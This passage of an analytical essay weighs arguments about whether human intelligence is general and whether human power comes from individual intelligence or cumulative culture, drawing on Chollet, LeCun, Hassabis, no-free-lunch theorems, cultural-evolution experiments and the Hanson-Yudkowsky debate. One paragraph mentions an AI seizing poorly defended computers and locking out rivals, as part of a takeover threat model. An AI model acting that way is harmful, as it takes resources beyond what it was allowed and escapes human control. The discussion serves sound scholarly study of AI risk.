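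*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. Chollet does not claim that it is, and offers his definition as a useful guide for research. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC, the set of abstract puzzles he built as a test based on that definition, might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

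The difference between learning efficiently and being powerful matters more for the argument about superintelligence. A machine that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person, but can finish it in an afternoon, would score badly on Chollet's measure and could still beat that person. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself. The number of games it needed would weigh heavily in Chollet's measure, but makes no difference to a person playing against it.

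### Chess, Moravec's paradox and the word "general"

LeCun's favourite example is chess. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, he points out that anyone can buy a $30 gadget that will beat them at it. He explained in a podcast, covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, that people have neither the speed nor the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. He adds in the Manyika interview that mathematicians could once make a career of filling in tables of logarithms, and that science fiction writers used to test a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral. Computers now do both better than people.

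In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. Many people consider Carlsen the greatest player in history, but he would lose badly to programs that are now not especially hard to write.

The paper also relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. It attributes this to evolution, which refined the abilities our ancestors needed to survive. Walking requires difficult computation, but it feels simple because their lives depended on it. We are therefore poor judges of how hard a task is, and so of how broad our own abilities are.

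The paper then argues that calling human intelligence general is circular. By "general" people may mean that an educated adult can do many different kinds of thing, or that humans can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. In both cases, the paper argues, people draw up the list of tasks by looking at what humans do, then call humans general because they can do the tasks on it. The list leaves out echolocation, which some animals do very well. LeCun made the same point in a talk at Columbia University, reported by Columbia Engineering, when he said that all the problems we can imagine are problems we can imagine.

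The chess example is weaker than it looks, because Carlsen's inferiority to a machine concerns how well he does in one domain rather than how many domains he can enter. Evolution never selected anyone for chess, so people's ability to play it at all is evidence of breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people adapt superbly to tasks of evolutionary importance but cannot adapt to many others "at a high level". If the standard for a high level is the best available machine, people fail at arithmetic too. But that means performance can go well beyond the human level, which people worried about superintelligence already believe.

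The charge of circularity is a better objection. If "general" just means "able to do what humans do", then humans are general by definition, and step 1 cannot explain their power over other species. Defenders can avoid the circle by choosing tasks without reference to human talents, such as flying fast or diving deep, which falcons and whales do better than unaided humans. Humans still do well at such tasks with the help of their machines.

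### The no free lunch theorem

Chollet's 2017 essay and the 2026 paper both appeal to mathematics for the stronger claim that nothing could be general. The result comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They consider a search through a finite set of points, each of which has a value from a finite set of possible values. The searcher learns the value of a point only by checking it. A search method is any rule that uses the points checked so far, and their values, to pick a new point. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, the theorem is:

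Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible problem f

- f is a problem, meaning one complete assignment of values to points.
- m is the number of different points the method checks.
- d is the list of values it finds, in order.
- P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a finds exactly that list on problem f after m checks.

Any score based only on the values found therefore has the same average for both methods. For example, averaged over all possible landscapes, someone looking for the highest point does no better by walking uphill than by walking downhill.

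A small case shows why. Suppose there are three points, each with the value 0 or 1, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible problems. A searcher may check two points and succeeds if she finds a 1. Whichever two she picks, both are 0 in exactly 2 of the 8 problems, so she succeeds in the other 6. Seeing the first value before choosing the second point doesn't help her, because across all 8 problems the value of one point carries no information about the others.

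Now suppose she knows that the values never fall from left to right. Only four problems remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. She finds a 1 in three of them if she checks the middle and the right, but in only two if she checks the left and the middle.

| Problems | Successes checking middle and right | Successes checking left and middle |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 where values never fall | 3 | 2 |
| The other 4 | 3 | 4 |
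| All 8 | 6 | 6 |

One search method can beat another on a set of problems because of how those problems are structured, but the no free lunch theorem guarantees that the other method does better by the same total amount on the remaining problems. This matters to the searcher only if she will ever encounter those remaining problems.

Structure alone does not help her choose which points to check. Suppose exactly one of the three points has a 1. This narrows the possibilities from eight problems to three, but checking any two points still finds the 1 in two of those three problems, so she has no reason to prefer one pair to another. Wolpert and Macready stress that the structure must be known and that the choice of method must reflect it. They describe a successful method as "aligned" with its problems. Algorithms for finding short routes work well because years of research fitted them to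 the kinds of routes people want to plan.

The theorem has limits that matter when it is applied to people. It counts checks and ignores computing time. It also leaves out methods that directly use a problem's structure, as people often do. A mechanic, for example, uses knowledge of how an engine works to choose a repair instead of trying repairs at random. Most importantly, methods have equal averages only if every problem counts equally or the weighting has a similar symmetry. Wolpert and Macready say it is "certainly true" that the problems people face do not have equal weights.

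By 2019 Chollet had accepted that the theorem averages uniformly over all problems, and that the tasks of practical relevance in our universe do not fit such an average. His case for specialisation then had to rest on evidence about people, such as the experiments on routes. This was an improvement on the 2017 essay, because humans and octopuses both score the same as blind guessing on the theorem's average, so the theorem cannot be used to distinguish them.

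Goldfeder and colleagues still use the theorem against definitions of AI that claim complete generality. They restate it as the claim that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, since the theorem doesn't involve energy. It is a good argument against a machine that does everything, but a weaker one against a machine that does many things, because what a machine learns from one task can help it with related ones.

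The theorem also doesn't imply that a broader method always does worse on the problems one cares about. In the three-point example, a searcher who checks the two ends succeeds in three of the four problems where values never fall, as does one who checks the middle and the right. When values never rise, the possible problems are 000, 100, 110 and 111, and the first searcher again succeeds in three of four, while the second succeeds in only two. Checking the ends is therefore the broader method, and it does no worse on either kind of problem. It does worse only on 010, where values rise and then fall.

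### Prediction rules that cover more and more worlds

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet makes a similar point about learning. *No Free Lunch*, by Strauss and Balasubramanian, describes a series of such theorems, which apply one insight to search, optimisation and generalisation. For prediction, the insight is that a forecaster who gives more probability to some sequences must give less to others. Someone who considers every sequence of coin flips equally likely will still give the next flip a 50% chance of heads after seeing a thousand heads in a row.

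People do not reason like that, and Yudkowsky takes Laplace's rule of succession as the simplest example of a better method. The rule suits someone who thinks a coin has a fixed bias and has no idea what it is. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

This rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin favours heads, the estimate soon reflects this, even though the rule does not assume it at the start.

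The logarithmic score, which rewards honest forecasts, also measures how much such a rule gains and loses. The figures below give the score as a penalty over 100 flips, rounded to whole bits, so lower is better.

| Forecasting rule | 73 heads, 27 tails | 50 heads, 50 tails | HTT repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% heads | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always 73% heads | 84 | 117 | 140 |
| Laplace's rule | 87 | 103 | 96 |

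The rule that always assigns 73% is specialised, so it does best in the environment it was designed for and badly in the others. Laplace's rule scores within 3 bits of it in that environment, and only 3 bits worse than the constant 50% rule when the flips are evenly split. Yudkowsky concludes that a general rule does have a disadvantage, but not a very large one.

The last column shows where Laplace's rule is itself narrow. In the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT, a person soon sees the pattern and becomes nearly certain that the next flip is heads. Laplace's rule has counted four heads and eight tails, so it gives heads a probability of 5/14, or about 36%. If the pattern continues, that estimate will settle at one third. Someone who said 50% for the first twelve flips, and then gave 99% to each flip that continued the pattern, would have a total log loss of about 13 bits over the hundred flips, compared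 with 96 for Laplace's rule.

Solomonoff induction is an idealised forecaster that considers every sequence a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, much as Legg and Hutter weight environments. It would learn any pattern with a compact description, including patterns no human could see, but no computer can run it, even in principle. Yudkowsky can then rank the forecasters by how many kinds of structured world they handle, from fewest to most: the fixed 73%, Laplace's rule, a person and Solomonoff induction.

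The ordering gives "more general" a definite meaning without requiring anything to be completely general, which answers the 2017 essay's use of the theorem. It does not show how far up the scale humans are, and the example favours people because HTT is the sort of pattern they notice. A short program could also generate a sequence in which each flip depended on whether the number of heads in the previous 40 was odd or even, but most people would never find that rule.

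Yudkowsky also uses the coin to answer the octopus argument, by separating two ways of being specialised. The part of a human brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always predicts 73% and cannot learn. Or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73% but changes with new evidence. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate would fall to 13%, and after ten thousand to just under 8%. A prior of this kind makes some things slower to learn, but not impossible. Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aeroplanes, even if the brain's movement centres could not do it by themselves.

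Everyone in the dispute agrees that humans are born with assumptions about the world. Chollet's examples show that these assumptions make some tasks much easier than others. To show that human learning is narrow in a way that matters, he would need examples in which people cannot make up the difference with study and tools, and the case for specialisation seems to depend on such examples.

### Turing machines and the number of possible functions

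The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded on X to remarks LeCun had made on a podcast. According to The Decoder, LeCun had called the generality of human intelligence an illusion, and Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, so its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In response to the chess example, he said that Carlsen may play imperfectly, but it is astonishing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

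LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to the share-trading platform Webull, and objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said that it is very inefficient at most computations under real constraints. Goldfeder and colleagues say it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing complete. They add that Turing completeness would not matter much anyway, because people with finite memory, time and attention handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

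Their argument is stronger on this point. A universal machine can run any program, but to learn something it must first find the right program. If that program is 100 bits long and the learner has no hint where to look, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates. At a billion a second, trying them all would take roughly 40 trillion years, thousands of times the age of the universe. People learn in years what they could never learn by such a search, so what makes them good learners must be something a bare Turing machine lacks. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is much better evidence for his view than his remark about Turing machines, because it concerns what people have done in the time available.

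The "tiny sliver" claim rests on a counting argument. Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat a patient from five symptoms, each present or absent. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A complete policy assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2³² possible policies, or about 4.3 billion. With ten symptoms there are 1,024 combinations, and the number of policies has 309 digits. To store an arbitrary policy for 60 symptoms, the doctor would need more than a billion billion bits of memory. No brain could represent more than a tiny fraction of the possible functions of even a modest number of inputs.

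All of this is true, but the argument has the same weakness as the appeal to the no free lunch theorem, because it counts every function equally. "Treat if at least three symptoms are present" is one of the 4.3 billion policies, and it has a short description. Fewer than 1 in 500 of the policies can be described in 22 bits or fewer, compared with the 32 needed to list the whole table, because there are too few short descriptions. Nearly all the rest are arbitrary lists of yes and no, with no pattern to learn. There is no reason to expect a disease to follow one of them, so a doctor loses very little by being unable to represent them.

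The argument also applies to any physical machine. Even a computer the size of a planet could represent only a tiny fraction of the functions of a few hundred inputs. Counting functions therefore cannot show that humans are specialised in a way that some future AI might not be. To show that, Goldfeder and colleagues would need examples of patterned, useful problems that machines can learn and people cannot. Some of their examples are of this kind, such as statistical inference in very many dimensions, and these are stronger evidence for their claim than the number of functions.

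### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to stop aiming at artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They argue that a goal for the field should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that the popular definitions of AGI fail this test. They consider definitions requiring performance in every computable environment infeasible, and those requiring only human-level breadth inconsistent, because that breadth isn't general. They also find Chollet's definition inconsistent, because he says human cognition is general only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms.

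Intelligence can be called general without covering every possible task, just as a general hospital doesn't treat every conceivable illness. The authors anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about words. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. If researchers believe that humans are general, they will try to imitate humans, and may neglect useful tasks that humans can't do.

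The proposed replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. It is measured by how quickly it learns new skills. The authors acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, but they drop the word "general" and reject his view that human performance should be the benchmark.

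The measure needs to account for more than learning speed. Suppose one system learns to predict protein structures in 1 day and to fold laundry in 20, while another takes 8 days for each. The first has the lower average learning time if protein structures carry more than about 63% of the weight, and otherwise the second does. The paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful, and treats that question as separate from its argument. Without an answer, nobody can say which of these two systems is the better SAI. Legg and Hutter faced the same problem when they had to choose weights for their environments. Measuring speed alone also ignores Chollet's warning about priors and experience, since a system that has already practised very similar tasks will seem to learn quickly.

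The paper predicts that SAI will come from specialised systems. It cites AlphaFold, which was built specifically to predict protein structures, and research showing that a network trained on several tasks can get worse at each of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. It acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when they share structure. It concludes that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, and that engineers should combine specialists when a job needs several. This argument is about what is efficient to build, so it could be right even if humans turned out to be very general.

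The definition still describes something very close to superintelligence. A system that could quickly learn to outdo people at anything they can do would soon meet Bostrom's definition, at least if it could keep the skills it acquired. The paper avoids the word "general", but the change of name would not reassure someone who fears such a machine.

### Where the disagreement is more than verbal

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". LeCun uses it for something that would work on all problems, and Hassabis uses it for something that works on a very wide range of them. Hassabis agrees that people cannot do everything, and LeCun agrees that they can do an impressive number of things, so human intelligence is general in Hassabis's sense but not in LeCun's. The argument about superintelligence needs only Hassabis's weaker sense, because practical tasks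 such as hunting mammoths don't require the ability to learn random functions.

Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with Hassabis about how far human learning extends beyond the tasks that evolution favoured. They think people adapt well only within that range, while Hassabis cites aeroplanes as evidence that human learning extends further. No theorem can settle this, because the answer depends on how well people learn unfamiliar things, how much they carry over from one subject to another, and how much of their success comes from their own minds rather than from what others have taught them.

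If a system that covers many tasks must be much worse at each than a specialist with the same resources, a society with good specialised tools might be able to compete with a broad machine. The theorem doesn't settle whether breadth must reduce performance this much, since the searcher who checked both ends of the row did no worse for her breadth in the worlds she was likely to meet. The loss in performance depends on how much structure real tasks share.

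Denying that humans are general does little to undermine the later steps of the argument. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. His reasons for not fearing them concern their goals, not whether humans are specialised. If anything, the chess example makes step 3 easier to believe. On LeCun's account, human ability is a set of adaptations good enough for survival on the savanna, and engineers have already surpassed some of them with a $30 gadget.

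## The case that human power comes from culture rather than individual intelligence

A brain that can learn a great deal might still achieve very little alone. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, and the ecologist Peter Richerson, hold that people are powerful mainly because they inherit knowledge from earlier generations, add a little and pass it on. *Can technology improve even though people* (2019), a press release about one of Boyd's experiments, gives the example of the kayak. Building one is complex and hard to understand even with modern science, yet the people who developed it lived in small villages without libraries or laboratories. Boyd accepts that intelligence matters for human adaptation, "but it is not enough".

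If this is right, step 2 of the superintelligence argument is wrong about why humans control other species. The AI researcher Katja Grace makes this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). She compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought to him from across the oceans. Bob's comfort took a lot of intelligence to produce, very little of it his own. He also benefits from better coordination through banks and the internet, while Alice has an occasional meeting between tribes.

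Grace concludes that a mind as smart as one human, with no society to draw on, should expect to do about as well as Alice. She adds that cleverness brings surprisingly little even within a rich society. People with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. But these people share the same stock of knowledge and have fairly similar minds, so the difference in their earnings is weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

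Alice and Bob have the same kind of brain, so their brains cannot explain why Bob has so much more. But a chimpanzee living in Bob's flat could not order drinks as Bob can. Human power must therefore also depend on something Bob has and the chimpanzee lacks, and much of the dispute is about what that is.

### How culture accumulates

Cumulative culture depends on techniques surviving long enough for someone to improve them. Researchers call this the ratchet effect because a ratchet lets a wheel turn forwards but not back. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* lists accurate copying and some capacity for innovation as the main mental requirements and adds that large, well-connected groups help.

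Copying has to be accurate because errors multiply. If making a fish trap takes 20 steps and an apprentice gets each one right 95% of the time, she makes the whole trap correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure rises to 82%. Teaching and language make copying more accurate. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, reports that laboratory groups that use them are more likely to accumulate improvements.

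Learners also need to be selective about whom they copy. If young hunters copy whoever brings home the most meat, good bows spread and bad ones disappear, even if nobody knows what makes a bow good. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 letter by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, cites laboratory evidence that infants, children and adults all look for signs of skill or success when choosing whom to learn from. Outside the laboratory, Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

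Copying and selection together are an optimisation process in Yudkowsky's sense, because they can produce an excellent bow that none of its makers could have designed alone. On this account, much of the optimisation that people credit to individual minds happened in populations over many lifetimes.

### A wheel that got faster

Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without coming to understand it better. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each weight had 12 positions, allowing 20,736 arrangements. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Everyone earned a bonus that depended partly on the next student's results, so nobody gained by hiding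 a good design.

The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass starts. After the five tries, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. The average prediction score barely changed, from 4.6 out of 10 to 4.5.

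In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory. This did not make the wheels improve noticeably faster, and only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse.

In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History who was not involved in the study, admired it but pointed out that the students did not tinker at random, and that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The experimenters acknowledged that good intuitions had sped up the search. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the task with 90 people. The wheels improved as before, but this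 time the written theories also improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants were trained to build wheels but tested on comparing finished ones.

The original experiment is therefore good evidence that designs can improve through copying, but it only weakly supports the claim that understanding plays no part. It also doesn't show that a chain of people does better than one person with the same number of tries. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reported an experiment with paper planes in which chains where each person learned from one predecessor improved about as much as individuals practising alone. One person can make as many attempts as a short laboratory chain, but nobody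 lives long enough to make as many as forty generations of kayak builders. The main advantage of culture may appear only over periods too long to study in a laboratory.

### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply had more general problem-solving ability than other apes, they should do better at every kind of problem. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this prediction with 16 physical and social tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and included tracking a hidden reward after it moved and using a stick to reach one. The social tasks included learning from a demonstration, understanding pointing and other cues, and working out what someone was trying to do.

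| Group | Number tested | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 105 | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | about 59% | 33–36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well overall at the physical tasks. Chimpanzees were better at three of them, including adding quantities and using the stick, while children were better at four others. The children beat both ape species at five of the six social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues infer that what sets humans apart early in life is a specialised ability to learn from and communicate with others. Children use this ability to absorb the skills of their group, which gives adults abilities that no other ape has. They think a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

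The chimpanzees that tied with the children in physical reasoning were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers, so the tie does not show how much of the difference between adults comes from culture and how much from brain maturation. A human also ran every test, which may have helped the children with the social tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like apes. Apes have much larger brains than these monkeys, so the tasks may be too coarse to reveal differences in general problem-solving.

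The social result is stronger, but it concerns individual minds. A two-year-old can learn from other people in ways an adult chimpanzee cannot, so the cultural account still depends on human brains being unusual. It differs from the account in step 2 on which unusual ability mattered.

### Stranded explorers and late farmers

Supporters of the cultural account often cite explorers who died in places where other people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, in country where the Yandruwandha people found enough to eat. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills were intelligent adults whose lives depended on finding food, and they failed because they lacked knowledge that local people had collected over generations.

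Stories like that of Burke and Wills are good evidence that a clever person can't quickly replace a tradition, but weaker evidence about how the tradition arose. Burke and Wills had months to learn what the Yandruwandha had learned over a far longer time, and that local knowledge may itself have come from many people reasoning well about plants and animals. The stories are also a skewed sample, because explorers who coped make less memorable examples.

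People with roughly modern anatomy lived in Africa perhaps 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so for some 96% of that time people with bodies and brains much like ours lived by foraging. *The acheulean handaxe* reports that many signs of modern behaviour appear at African sites 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and return later. An improvement in the brain could explain why they appeared but not why they disappeared. The pattern would fit better if groups lost knowledge and later rediscovered it, although according to the paper, neither of the two prevailing explanations for the faster change in this period is convincing.

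Climate could also explain the delay before farming. Richerson and Boyd have themselves argued that conditions during the last ice age changed too quickly for farming to take hold. If so, people may have had the brains and much of the knowledge they needed, but farming had to wait for a more stable climate. The delay does show that a modern brain was not enough for farming, but someone who accepts step 2 can agree with that.

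### The Tasmanian dispute

Societies whose people had the same kind of brain have also differed greatly in power at the same time. In the 18th century Europeans had firearms and ocean-going ships, while Tasmanians hunted with rocks and crude clubs, according to a Discover magazine article quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). The Tasmanians' ancestors had brought sophisticated toolmaking skills with them 34,000 years earlier, when they crossed a land bridge that the sea later covered. In 2004 Henrich proposed that the island's population, about 4,000 in the 18th century, had at some point become too small to maintain its more complex skills.

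In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or talent, and the best of them is the one whom the next generation copies. The average skill changes in each generation by:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- Δz is the change in average skill.
- α is the skill a learner typically loses in copying.
- β is how much learners' results vary.
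- N is the number of people who share knowledge.
- ε is a constant, about 0.577.

A larger population has more learners, so it is more likely to include one whose skill makes up for the usual loss. Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. With 4,000 people, skill rises by about 1.9 points per generation. With 400 people, it falls by about 0.4. The break-even population is about 616. If a skill is harder to copy and α is 8, the break-even population is about 1,674. A shrinking population should therefore first lose the skills that are hardest to copy.

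In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues attacked both the model and the evidence for it. One of their objections was that the effect of population disappears if people learn only from their parents or copy the majority. Henrich and colleagues replied that people usually learn from their parents first and then update if they see someone more successful. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p, so the effect of population disappears only if p is zero. With p = 0.1, skill in the population of 4,000 rises by only 0.19 points per generation, but the break-even population is still 616.

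*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses a stronger objection to the model, which concerns how learners' results vary. Henrich's formula assumes a distribution with many exceptional successes, so going from 400 learners to 4,000 raises the expected best result by about 1.8 standard deviations. With an ordinary bell curve, the gain would be only about two thirds of a standard deviation, and population size would matter much less.

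The critics also doubt that Tasmania suffered an overall loss. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) reports that they concluded the Tasmanian record contradicts the population models. The paper-plane study cites a review that found Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but then made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. Henrich and colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it.

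Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that, among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food and other resources predicts the complexity of tools better than population does. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a finding that more than two thirds of tests do not support the population hypothesis, and *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions small populations that kept very complex technology. Henrich and colleagues reply that such tests often use census figures, but that the relevant number is how many people share information, including people in neighbouring groups.

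That defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can count the people who shared information in a prehistoric society. The experimental results are mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill. But in the paper-plane experiment, people who could learn from two or four predecessors made no progress over the generations, possibly because they had too many designs to keep in mind. The claim about population size is the weakest part of the cultural account, though the evidence that people copy selectively does not depend on it.

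### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a different explanation of human success in 2010. He argued that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", surviving by working out how things behave and using that knowledge to overcome the defences of plants and animals. In his account, reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more useful. For example, knowledge of how antelopes move is worth sharing, and language lets the whole band use it.

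Pinker allows culture a large role but denies that it could have accumulated so much without people who were good at reasoning. Morin thinks the two accounts are compatible, and some supporters of the cultural account also describe a feedback loop between brains and knowledge. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* presents cultural learning and competition to outwit rivals as the two main explanations for a runaway process in which human brains roughly tripled in size. If useful knowledge gave an advantage to people who could learn more of it, and better learners then produced more useful knowledge, it makes little sense to ask how much of human power comes from intelligence and how much from culture.

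Chimpanzees are another reason to doubt that culture is the whole explanation. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with humans, in the richest surroundings available to captive apes, but they did only about half as well as toddlers on the social tasks. Captive apes also have not taken up human technology and improved it over generations. This suggests that access to human knowledge is not enough without the ability to absorb it. That missing ability could be the social learning that Herrmann and colleagues found in children, so the evidence from apes does not show that general problem-solving made the difference.

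Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied briefly to Grace on Twitter. Against her claim that superhuman AI might not be able to overpower humanity, he gave the example of ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. He seems to mean that nature already contains extremely powerful machinery, and that people cannot build things like it only because they have not worked out how. He also wrote that humans cannot be stacked into superintelligent corporations, in reply to a different part of Grace's essay, where she asks why arguments for the danger of AI would not apply equally to companies.

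Soares's remark about corporations also bears on the cultural account. A hundred people who cannot follow a proof individually still cannot follow it as a committee, so some results may need a single mind better than any human one. Grace can accept this, because she claims that groups accumulate what their members find, not that they think as a single mind. Her best example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. Soares's remark is a good reason to think that a superintelligence could do things no company can, but not that humans became powerful through individual brilliance.

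### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a version of this question on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. They debated whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the economy, or whether it would have to keep trading knowledge with everyone else to progress.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help to improve one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.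 Hanson's explanation was that tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. By recursivity he meant how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own further improvement. He thinks this feedback could drive an intelligence explosion, and he named it as a main reason why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would gain more from past successes than teams of people with tools.

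Hanson also argued that a leader pulls further ahead when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. He thought leads shrink when competitors need one another's products and can copy one another's ideas. The first kind of life to succeed on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, while the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller advantages. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases. Yudkowsky agreed that these factors matter, but pointed out that an AI might seize poorly defended computers and then keep other AIs off them.

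Leaked ideas can delay or prevent one project from outgrowing the rest of the world. Suppose a project starts with 1% of the world's productive capacity and grows by 20% each round, while the rest of the world grows by 10%. The project becomes larger than everyone else combined after 53 rounds. If its ideas leak enough to raise everyone else's growth to 15%, this takes 108 rounds. If they leak completely, everyone grows at the same rate and the project never overtakes the rest. Whether the project could keep its growth advantage for 108 rounds also depends on how long a round takes, and Yudkowsky expected an AI's rounds to be short.

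Grace gives an economic reason to side with Hanson. People who want to be rich rarely try to invent a private civilisation; they sell their work and buy what others make. Grace expects moderately superhuman AI systems to be in the same position, so that most of what they discovered would add to the shared stock of knowledge, and payment for their work would probably go to their owners. This is plausible for systems somewhat better than one person, but less so for a system that could do the work of a whole research community and so produce thousands of small insights itself.

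### What happens to step 2

Someone persuaded by the cultural account would rewrite step 2 to say, roughly, that humans gained control over other species through an unusual ability to learn from one another, used by many connected people over thousands of generations. On this account, reasoning still helped by making people better at choosing what to copy and what to try, but a clever human without a society never controlled much.

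If human power comes from culture, a single machine somewhat more intelligent than a person would be more like a very talented new colleague. To match humanity, it would need access to what humanity knows, or thousands of years' worth of discoveries of its own, and a position from which it could use them. The view that individual intelligence made humanity powerful suggests instead that such a machine should be somewhat more powerful than humanity.

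The cultural account weakens the precedent, but it doesn't show that machines would be safe. It sets no limit on how well a machine could learn from others, and Grace's own best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating. The writer Magnus Vinding also asks how far machines would inherit human culture, which is a question about AI rather than human history.

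Everyone in this dispute, including Henrich, accepts that something about human brains was necessary for human power. Defenders of the original argument can fall back on this claim, but it doesn't establish step 4, which assumes that having more of the same thing brings greater control. Something can be necessary for control even if having more of it doesn't increase control.

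## Evidence on how general human learning is

A tradition is useful only to people who can learn it, so the cultural account still has to explain how one kind of brain can learn kayak building, chess and accountancy. The possible explanations are again one compact method of learning or a set of specialised mechanisms. The evidence comes from mental tests, logic puzzles, brain surgery on ferrets, training programmes and a video game designed to be confusing.

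### The g factor

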